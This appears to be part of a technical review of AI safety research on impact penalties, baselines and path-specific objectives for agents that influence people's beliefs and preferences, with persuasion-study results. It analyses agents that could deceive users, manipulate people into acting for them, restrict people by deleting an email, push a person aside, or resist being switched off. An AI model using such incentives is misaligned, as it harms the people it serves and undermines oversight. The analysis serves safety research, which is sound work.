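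Under ParetoUD, each new self that a persuasive agent could bring about also gets a veto. A reachability penalty, by contrast, almost disappears if the agent is persuasive enough to reverse whatever it does. But ParetoUD also lets a single dissenting self block an otherwise good policy, and in all three examples in the table, the agent does nothing. The constrained objective is just as cautious, since it forbids any influence on how preferences develop, including influence that everyone would welcome.

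One could argue that an agent should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, whose energetic self seems a better guide to what is good for her. None of the objectives can do this unless the designer picks the right self in each case, because they use only the possible actions, changes of state and rewards, which are the same for Bob and Diana.

The same goes for the 2022 penalty. Suppose we score three steps by Bob's actual, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. Showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 by his actual preferences and −300 by each of the other two, for a total of −500. Leaving him alone scores 30 by each, for a total of 90. The penalty therefore protects Bob, but if Diana's scores are the same, it also leaves her on the sofa.

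Nothing in the behaviour of Bob's normal self or his conspiracy-theorist self fixes a common scale for their scores, so changing the numbers doesn't resolve the conflict. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, his normal self arguably should have scored it far below −100. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and so on without end. The reader of Armstrong's essay found this same problem.

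*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The paper expresses cautious optimism because people help each other acceptably without having settled whose preferences count.

### Limits on influence

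Later work has tried to find something between permitting all influence and forbidding it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor bad in itself. They keep beliefs and preferences as separate parts of the state and treat them differently. For factual beliefs that shape what someone wants, the expected error must not increase. Preferences have no equivalent of error, so Kanwal and Tran limit how far they may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them:

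$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here d is a distance between preference states, π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the baseline policy, which for a teaching system might be what a human tutor would do. This distance may never exceed a maximum, and its sum over time may not exceed a budget. Unlike the 2022 penalty, these are hard limits, so an agent can't offset a large shift with enough engagement.

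The details need more work. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but it applies to the total gap at each step, so an agent could reach it in a single step. The budget restricts lasting changes the most. With a budget of 10, a permanent gap of 0.1 uses it up in 100 steps, while a gap of 1 that lasts five steps uses only half. And because the formula averages preferences before comparing them, the gap can be zero even if an agent is equally likely to push a moderate person to either political extreme.

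Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments, and leave others to choose the distance, the limits and the baseline. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Helping someone lose the desire to drink would use up an agent's budget, just as encouraging that desire would. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) likewise says that legitimate preference change is hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

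### Holding people to their earlier values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines what could go wrong if assistants keep favouring the values people used to hold. In its model, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls their values towards it. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society change, and people gradually learn the new ones from experience.

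The model's rules imply a simple formula for how far people fall behind. If the best values move at a steady speed v, and everyone is in the same position, each person's values trail them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

where w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the assistant never updates its estimate, the gap keeps growing. This is the main danger of using initial preferences as the yardstick, and Tomašev and colleagues call it value lock-in.

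The model counts this as a loss because it assumes that there is a best set of values at any given time. That may be reasonable for norms that help people coordinate, but there is no correct taste in music for the listener to have. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh together the values of a person's past, present and future selves. A designer who adopted it would still have to choose the weights, as Carroll and colleagues did when they made theirs equal.

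### Real change and noise

Even with an agreed standard, a penalty needs a way to distinguish changed preferences from inconsistent answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. The study lasted up to two weeks and involved no attempt by an AI system to influence participants.

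A penalty that compared one early answer with one later answer would therefore often count a shift that the agent didn't cause. Asking the same questions repeatedly would help to estimate how much a person's answers vary without the agent's influence. But Keswani and colleagues also found signs of real change, as some participants came to base their decisions on fewer features of the patients. Such a change could come from careful thought or from fatigue, and people's choices alone don't show which. To make the penalty depend on which it was, a designer would have to ask people why they had changed their minds.

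## What to compare with when people learn and react

A penalty for changing someone's mind depends on what the person would otherwise have thought, and researchers disagree about how to define that baseline. Turner and colleagues compare each of the agent's actions with doing nothing for one step. Klassen and colleagues compare with the moment before the robot started, and Carroll and colleagues compare with a hypothetical user who sees random recommendations. The choice rarely matters for a vase, unless something like a conveyor belt or a gust of wind could move it, but it matters constantly for people because they learn things without the agent and react to what it tells them.

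### Four days under each baseline

Suppose the state records four facts about a person, and the deviation is the number of facts that differ from the baseline. On Monday, a neighbour tells the person that the library is closing. On Tuesday, the agent mentions a free Italian class, and the person believes it. They enrol on Wednesday and make a friend at the first class on Thursday. The agent does nothing on the other three days, and without the agent the person would never have heard of the class.

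| Day | New fact | Starting state | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise with rollouts | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Knows the library is closing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Believes there is a free class | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wednesday | Has enrolled | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thursday | Has a new friend | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **1** | **3** | **6** |

The rollouts column assumes that the agent foresees the enrolment and the friendship, and compares its two simulations on Thursday.

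With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised every day for the neighbour's news, even though the agent had nothing to do with it. Telling the neighbour that nobody is home lowers the agent's total penalty from 10 to 6, so the agent gains by keeping the person from learning anything from anyone. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, sending the neighbour away raises the total penalty from 6 to 10, because the person would have heard the news if the agent had done nothing.

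The starting-state baseline also penalizes an agent for moving beliefs away from where they started when most people would welcome the change. For example, in the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving them evidence against those theories in conversation. Belief fell by 10.7 points even among participants with low trust in AI. Among participants whose social circles most reinforced the belief, it ended up 7.3 points lower than in a control group.

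The stepwise baseline includes the new belief as soon as it exists. The agent receives a penalty of 1 on Tuesday and 0 on Wednesday and Thursday. The later penalties are 0 however deviation is measured, because on those days the agent's action is the same as the baseline action.

A baseline of inaction from the start compares the person with a version of themselves who never heard of the class, and the difference between the two grows over time. The new friend might introduce the person to other people, one of whom could offer them a job. Each of these events adds to the deviation, even though the agent spoke only once. Lindner and colleagues describe this result for any environment that is very sensitive to ordinary actions. No penalty weight works well there, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from random drift.

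They suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. If the person would have been just as likely to make a friend that week without the class, the friendship adds nothing to the deviation. This helps with drift, but an average leaves out what a particular person was going to do, which was the right comparison for the visitor who might knock over a vase.

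It is also hard to say what would happen without the agent. Turner pointed out that people who saw an AI do nothing would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another one. The person in the example might then have heard about the class from a different assistant.

### The dispute over clinginess

In 2018, Turner called an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from having them. Comparing with inaction from the start gives an agent a reason to be clingy. Once it has mentioned the class, it can lower its penalty by stopping the person from enrolling, for example by deleting an email from the college. The deviation then stays at 1, and the total is 3 instead of 6.

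Turner's solution was to exclude people's reactions from the penalty. The agent's effects are compared with an imagined world in which it does nothing but the person behaves as if they had seen it act. The person enrols in both worlds, so the enrolment adds no penalty. However, some reactions are possible only if the agent has actually acted. If it pushes a vase towards someone who then decides to smash it, the person in the imagined world has no vase within reach, so the agent is still penalised for the decision. Turner therefore repeated the comparison at every time step, starting from what had actually happened so far.

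This fixes the clinginess, but he saw that it also lets an agent avoid the penalty by getting people to do its work. Suppose a garden robot could mow faster without a fence, and tearing the fence down would change ten facts. The robot's penalty is 10 if it tears the fence down itself, but only 1, for the changed belief, if it convinces the owner that the fence is rotten and the owner tears it down.

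Turner concluded that there might be a basic trade-off in how much responsibility an agent has for people's reactions. If it is responsible for all of them, it has a reason to restrict people, and if it is responsible for none, it has a reason to use them. He could not find a way, without relying on human values, to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something else, after which the person decides to break it.

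Krakovna liked the step-by-step comparison and suggested extending it to anything in the environment that reacts, human or not. But she thought the incentive to work through people could be very bad. She also doubted that an agent penalized for people's reactions would try to keep them from acting, since that is itself a large effect. Such an agent might simply avoid influencing people unduly.

Her reply works if the state records people's freedom to act and gives it enough weight. Add a fifth fact to the example, which is whether anyone is stopping the person from enrolling, and give it a weight of w. Deleting the email now costs the agent w a day. Over k days it costs wk and saves 1 + 2 + … + k, because the person's life would otherwise have moved one fact further from the baseline each day. The agent leaves the email alone only if

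$$w > \frac{k+1}{2}$$

For the two days in the table, w has to be above 1.5, and over 30 days it has to be above 15.5. The longer the agent looks ahead, the more weight the designer must put on freedom. Counting only losses would also help, since enrolling and making a friend mostly open up new options. In another exchange with Krakovna, Turner noted that an agent penalized for gains has a reason to stop people from doing anything new in response to its actions.

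Krakovna proposed a different trade-off, in which the stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to undo its own work but allows manipulation, while a baseline of inaction from the start prevents manipulation but leaves that incentive in place. She wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

### How far rollouts help

Rollouts penalize an agent with the stepwise baseline in advance for the reactions it foresees. They raise the penalty for mentioning the class from 1 to 3, and the penalty for deceiving the fence's owner from 1 to 11, which is more than the robot's penalty for tearing the fence down itself. The agent also has no reason to interfere on Wednesday, because it has already been penalized for the enrolment.

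The incentive to restrict people remains, but it now applies before the agent speaks. If the agent describes the class so drearily that the person doesn't enrol, its penalty is 1 instead of 3. Turner worried that an agent would try to limit people's reactions in advance as much as it could. Krakovna thought this property was good overall because it also keeps an agent from causing harm through long chains of events.

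A rollout covers only the reactions that the agent predicts, so the agent is not penalized for any reaction it misses. Shen and colleagues found that language models predict individual changes of mind poorly.

Lindner and colleagues also criticize the usual rollout for assuming that the agent goes idle after its current action. An agent that jumps is then penalized as if it couldn't plan its landing. Similarly, a medical assistant that tells someone their scan shows a lump would be penalized for the panic that would follow if it stopped there, even if its next sentence explains that the lump is harmless. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would really do next.

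Rollouts also discourage corrections. Suppose the agent learns on Wednesday morning that the class costs £400. In Wednesday's stepwise baseline, the person believes the class is free, enrols and makes a friend. Telling them the price would change all three facts, so the agent incurs a further penalty of 3 if it corrects its mistake and none if it keeps quiet. The open front door posed the same problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika, gives a driving version. Once a car has accelerated towards a red light, hitting a pedestrian there is the default and adds no penalty, while braking probably does.

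Comparing with inaction from the start works well for corrections. If the agent tells the person the price before they enrol, its total penalty is 1 instead of 6. But it would get the same reduction by undoing a true belief. An agent rewarded for telling the person about a class that really is free could collect the reward on Tuesday, then lower its penalty on Wednesday by claiming that the class is full.

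Krakovna proposes rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, such as every day on which the person is correctly informed. If that isn't possible, the designer can restart the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The new baseline would include the person's belief in the free class, so the agent would gain nothing by undoing it, but it would also include any mistaken belief.

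Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to continuing rewards. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with success. Many tasks have no single end point. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### The effect of a conversation

Social scientists face a similar choice when they measure how a conversation changes someone's views. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, distinguish several effects, two of which closely resemble the inaction baselines:

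$$\tau_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi) - Y(\pi')] \qquad\quad \tau_{A_t} = \mathbb{E}[Y(H_t, a_t) - Y(H_t, a'_t)]$$

Y is the outcome, such as the person's opinion afterwards. The first formula compares two ways of conducting the whole conversation, π and π′, much as the baseline of inaction from the start does. The second keeps the conversation so far, H_t, fixed and changes only the next message, a_t, as the stepwise baseline does.

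The first effect is easier to measure. Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare the averages, if each chatbot behaves consistently with everyone. The second is difficult to measure because people help produce the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a rude chatbot that talks to a therapist, whose replies make it less rude, and to an internet troll, who trades insults with it. The two people differ in ways that affect both the messages they receive and the opinions they end up with. Few long conversations are alike, so there may also be no comparable case in which the chatbot sent a different message.

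An agent that used ordinary chat logs to learn how much its messages change people's minds could therefore mistake traits those people already had for its own influence. A randomized trial avoids this error, but its average result doesn't show how much the messages changed any particular person.

### When silence is an answer

Both inaction baselines need a default action. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the right default is often not obvious and leave the choice to later work. For an agent that talks, the natural default is to say nothing, but someone who has asked a question will read something into the silence.

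Suppose a person finds a mushroom, is 50% sure it is safe to eat, and asks the agent whether it is. The mushroom is poisonous. If the agent doesn't reply, the person assumes it would have warned them of any danger and becomes 70% sure. The truth would lower their confidence to 2%, and a lie would raise it to 95%. If they had looked it up themselves, they would have been 5% sure. The table shows how far the truth and the lie would each leave them from each baseline, in percentage points.

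| Baseline | Belief in the baseline | Deviation for the truth | Deviation for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person asked | 50% | 48 | 45 |
| Silence after the question | 70% | 68 | 25 |
| The person's own search | 5% | 3 | 90 |

With silence as the baseline, the agent's penalty for telling the truth is more than twice its penalty for lying. It gets no penalty for staying silent, although silence alone made the person 20 points more confident about eating a poisonous mushroom.

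A reader of Krakovna's 2020 essay asked whether an impact measure should treat a default outcome that kills someone differently from a harmless one. Krakovna replied that doing nothing is like never having deployed the agent, and that a death that would have happened without the agent isn't part of its impact. This reasoning is reasonable when the agent is inactive from the start, since a person with no assistant would have asked a friend or looked the mushroom up. But it doesn't justify the agent staying silent after a question, because by then the person may be relying on it for the answer.

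In the same discussion, Turner suggested replacing the inaction baseline with a "dumber" policy, trained to represent what should normally happen. For an agent that answers questions, this could be a plain assistant that gives standard answers. The agent would no longer be penalized just for answering, but it would be penalized for answering better than the plain assistant. For example, if the standard answer were out of date, the correct one would count as a deviation.

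### Baselines designed for minds

A penalty could also borrow comparisons from persuasion experiments, such as the person's own search, as in the last row of the table. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. In the statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a range of −0.09 to 0.13. A penalty relative to search would therefore have been close to zero on average, while a penalty relative to people's earlier beliefs would have covered everything they learned.

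A second trial with 1,711 people found no difference between an ordinary chatbot and versions instructed to persuade or flatter. The chatbots date from 2024 and earlier, so stronger models may persuade better. As Luettgau and colleagues note, most search engines now include AI summaries, so searching for oneself is no longer a baseline for what a person would have learned without AI.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used information cards as the comparison instead. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, some participants talked to a model that was steering them towards one view, while others turned over cards on the same subject that also favoured one side. This comparison isolates what the conversation adds to one-sided information, which suits a study of manipulation. It would be too lenient as a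 baseline for a penalty, because an agent that only selected facts as one-sidedly as the cards did would receive little or no penalty.

### Public deliberation as the standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, randomly sampled citizens give their views on a set of proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, which were held between 2019 and 2023 and had 393 to 962 participants each. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour.

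They then recruited 4,088 people in the US and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Each person's two ratings differed by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations (p = 0.02 for politics and p = 0.01 for chatbots). People who had talked about travel did not show this pattern (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so talking to a chatbot was not enough by itself to produce it. The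 six models did not differ significantly overall in how they influenced people.

Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations (+0.03). The spread of opinions shrank by 0.13 points in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the conversations, though this growth was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

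A designer who adopts this standard assumes that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to change people's minds. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can agree on this even if they disagree about which way opinion should move. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. A model might inform people better than a poll did, in which case it would be wrong to penalize it for the difference.

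The benchmark has further problems as the basis for a penalty. Its main test measures whether opinions move in a similar pattern across proposals, so a model that shifted opinion three times as far as the poll did on every proposal would get a perfect score. The polls also provide group averages, which can't show what one person would have concluded after deliberating.

The standard also changes what a baseline is for. Krakovna wrote that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. Very few people would take part in a deliberative poll by default. Suppose average support for a proposal is 5.0, deliberation would raise it to 5.8, and talking to an agent raises it to 5.6. The agent's deviation from the standard is 0.2 if it has the conversation and 0.8 if it stays silent. It would then have a reason to raise the proposal with people who never asked about it, and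 to move them towards 5.8 by whatever method worked. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target, since a model could reach the same opinions as a poll by very different means.

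## Whether a penalty can separate harmful from harmless influence without a theory of value

Choosing deliberative polling as a standard is a value judgement. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that an impact measure must depend on human values if it is to prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent able to do useful things.

Any two of these are easy to combine. Shah's example was a fixed penalty of 1.01 for taking any action, slightly more than the agent can gain from its main goal in Turner's scheme. This penalty requires no knowledge of values and prevents catastrophes, but the agent never acts. Without the penalty, the agent is useful but dangerous. An agent that had correctly learned what people value could be both safe and useful, but its measure would then depend on values.

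Shah said he hadn't proved this claim or given other people enough reason to believe it. The claim covers every possible measure, including those nobody has thought of, but he supported it with particular cases. For example, he doubted that an agent using Turner's penalty could design a robot to care for elderly people. He expected the penalty would either rule the project out or be loose enough to permit some catastrophic plan as well.

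Turner replied that people often mistake a problem they can't yet solve for an impossible one, and that he had worked on his method for only two months. He also pointed to the approval incentive, which comes from people's ability to switch the agent off. Shah answered that the more the method relies on people's approval, the less independent of values it becomes, and that he would call it value learning if it relied mainly on approval. The two were partly using different standards, because the designer in Turner's method supplies no values, but people's values still affect the penalty.

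Shah eventually asked only that each new proposal explain how it avoids his argument. Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agreed with him, but she didn't think a measure had to be independent of values. She thought it could use some information about human preferences without needing a full account of what people want, though she was unsure how much easier this would be. She also thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* expresses a similar hope, that preserving an agent's ability to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than guaranteeing that it learns the right goal.

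### A bucket of water and a museum

Krakovna illustrated the need for human input with an example from Stuart Armstrong. A bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, and the agent would knock it in by following its path. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the owner may mind a great deal if it is special in some way. The spill is equally irreversible in both cases, so a measure that contains no information about the owner's preferences has no basis for treating them differently.

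In an exchange with Armstrong, Krakovna suggested that the designer could lower the overall penalty weight for an urgent task, such as putting out a fire at the other end of the pool. The designer could also put more weight on the states in which the special water is still in the bucket. She thought the agent might infer some of the relevant human preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. Armstrong agreed that a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them.

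A similar problem with beliefs is harder to fix. Suppose Ana and Ben live in different towns, and each is 30% sure that their local museum opens on Sundays. An agent makes them both 90% sure. It has corrected Ana, whose museum does open on Sundays, but deceived Ben, whose museum doesn't.

Both beliefs have moved by 60 percentage points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory, is 1.15 bits for both. Any other formula that uses only the beliefs before and after will also give equal results, because its two inputs are the same in both cases.

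Giving museum hours more weight doesn't help, because it raises both penalties equally. The bucket's owner only has to say how much the water matters, but for beliefs someone also has to say which direction of change is worse.

The truth can supply that direction. An agent that knows whether a museum opens on Sundays can tell the correction from the deception without knowing anything about Ana's or Ben's values. A penalty could then apply only when a belief moves further from the truth. It could measure this by comparing beliefs with facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with a buyer's beliefs and the real features of a house.

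But suppose Cara is 30% sure that her friends are planning a surprise party, and the agent makes her 90% sure. The party is real, so her numbers are the same as Ana's. Only information about what Cara wants can show that the agent has spoiled something for her.

### How much each remedy asks of the designer

The table compares four penalties. The last is based on each person's expected reward and gives no credit for improvements, as in Klassen and colleagues' capped formula. For this penalty, we assume the designer thinks Ana and Ben are each 50% likely to want to visit. We also assume that they go only if they are more than 50% sure the museum is open, and that a wasted trip reduces a person's reward by 1. Finally, we assume the designer thinks Cara is 50% likely to want a surprise, which would then add 1 to her reward.

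| What the penalty measures | Ana, corrected | Ben, deceived | Cara, told about the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Size, with double weight on museum hours | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss of accuracy | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loss of expected reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weighting facts by importance requires the least from a designer, who needs only ten weights for ten facts and doesn't have to say which outcome is better. But to separate Ana from Ben, the designer has to weight whole states instead, and give more weight to states in which people are right. Ten two-valued facts make 1,024 states, and once the weights reflect how desirable each state is, the designer has written down much of a value function.

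Choosing features can require fewer judgements. A designer who decides that accurate beliefs are better than inaccurate ones has made one judgement that covers any number of facts. But it is still a judgement about values, and it gives the wrong answer for Cara.

Expected reward comes closest to value learning. The designer needs a list of things people might want, the probability of each, and a model of how people act on what they know. If the list omits the wish to be surprised, the penalty for telling Cara falls to zero. But the designer doesn't have to know which item on the list is right, and because of the cap, the agent only has to recognise losses.

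That cap also answers an argument Turner once made for keeping values out of the measure. He reasoned that a measure that reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones would already solve alignment, because an agent could maximize its opposite. But if the measure ignores improvements, the best possible score is zero, and an agent can get it by doing nothing. So a measure can have enough information to identify harm but not enough to determine what the agent should do.

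Turner later stopped endorsing the list of requirements that included this argument. Another of his reasons is harder to dismiss. Designers want an impact penalty in case the agent has learned the wrong values, but a penalty that relies on the same learning can fail at the same time.

### Removing the reason to change someone's mind

One group of researchers avoids ranking beliefs and preferences. Instead of measuring how much an agent changes a person's mind, they try to remove its reason for doing so. They use causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decision, its reward and other relevant variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks, a simple diagram has these arrows:

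- posts shown → the user's later opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks
- the user's original opinions → the user's later opinions

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use a diagram like this to define a control incentive. The user's later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward, so the program may be able to get more clicks by changing them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through the user's opinions, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the program has a control incentive over opinions. In symbols, the condition is

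$$\mathbb{E}[U_{W_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

U is the reward when the program follows an optimal policy. On the left, everything stays the same except the opinions, W, which take the value they would have had under some other decision d. The condition must hold for every optimal policy.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds the impact incentive, which a 2025 revision of the earlier paper also covers. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from its baseline value, whether or not the movement helps the agent. Suppose we delete the arrow from opinions to clicks. The program no longer gains from changing opinions, so the control incentive disappears. But the posts that attract the most clicks may still change people's opinions, and if they do, the impact incentive remains.

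If a side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward as a user's opinions move away from a baseline, the opinions affect the reward directly. Carey points out that this creates a control incentive, so the agent will try to hold the opinions near the baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, warn that such an agent may try to keep people from developing new interests. The agent that deletes the college's email to stop someone from enrolling in a class has this kind of incentive.

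### Giving no credit for a changed mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different reward. They call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximizes the first of these expressions, and an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes the second:

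$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Z_a is the delicate part of the state after action a, and Z_ā is what that part would have been after a default action ā. The second agent gets credit for what its action achieves directly, but not for what it achieves by changing the delicate part.

A reader of *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, described a case that shows the difference. A program suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They click on a cat post half the time and on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading the panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary program shows pandas. With a path-specific objective, the program calculates as if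 the user's opinion of pandas never changed. Under that assumption, five panda posts get only 0.66 clicks on average, so the program shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. The agent can take the long route for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and get 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as if the person would still be in the way after a push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. The researchers consider this sensible, since the agent adapts to what has happened without aiming for it. The objective would give the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

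With a path-specific objective, the designer never has to decide whether it is good to like pandas, but still has to decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. So the method doesn't fully avoid the problem Shah raised for impact measures, even though it isn't one. The designer also needs a source for the default action, just as with a baseline. The paper suggests using a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or its present value.

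The method also doesn't separate helpful influence from harmful influence. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each museum ticket it sells, and beliefs about opening hours are delicate. The agent then has no reason to deceive Ben or to correct Ana. Similarly, if a student's knowledge were delicate, a tutoring program rewarded for correct answers would earn no reward for teaching.

### Beliefs that change together

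Armstrong and Gorman found that the objective can fail even against deliberate manipulation. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents to get them to buy expensive items. A sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to someone with a mace comes to overrate it and buys one. The designer therefore makes the player's ranking of the weapons delicate and has the program predict what players would buy if that ranking hadn't changed.

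Watching a mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. Every player the program has observed either learned about maces and came to overrate them, or did neither. The data therefore can't show whether players buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned how to use it. If the program adopts the second explanation, it predicts that players will buy the mace even with their original ranking, and it keeps matching them with opponents who use maces.

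More data might include a few players who know how to use a mace without overrating it, but those players could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The program might then choose everyone's opponents based on what this one person did.

Experiments don't fully solve this problem because, over several time steps, they can't isolate an action's effect along only some of the paths in a diagram without further assumptions. Carey notes that a side-effect penalty has an advantage here because it can compare the range of opinions under two policies, which researchers can measure by trying each policy on a different group of people.

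### Influence that nobody aimed at

Path-specific objectives don't stop the robot from breaking the vase in its way. A designer could declare the vase delicate, but the robot's reward depends only on reaching the far side, and breaking the vase doesn't help it get there. Each route therefore has the same value under the path-specific objective as under the ordinary one, and the robot still walks through the vase. Similarly, the robot that leaves the dishes in the wrong cupboard gains nothing from the next person's false belief, so there is no incentive for a path-specific objective to remove. Researchers developed side-effect penalties for these cases.

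Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people can think critically while others push them in many directions. But they add that the posts a person finds most interesting may be the ones that would radicalize them. Nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable.

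Their second experiment shows what happens when it isn't. They simulated recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics, whether or not its objective rewards the change in their preferences.

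The line between aimed and unaimed influence can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about a program that learns to predict the total reward after each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. If the diagram treats the real reward as the program's goal, the program has a control incentive over the future states that lead to it. Those states become side effects if the diagram treats the prediction as the goal instead, even though the program and any harm it does are the same.

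Using both methods would cover more cases, but Ward and colleagues caution that adding an impact penalty would bring back some of the incentives that the path-specific objective removes. Carey suggests choosing between them according to the danger. A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users and leaves them free to develop new interests. If the danger is that other people's posts will lead users into extremism, an impact penalty gives the recommender an incentive to suppress those posts. A designer who uses a penalty for this purpose has to decide which opinions to protect and has to want the agent to resist other people's influence. Turner called such agents clingy and regarded this as a fault.
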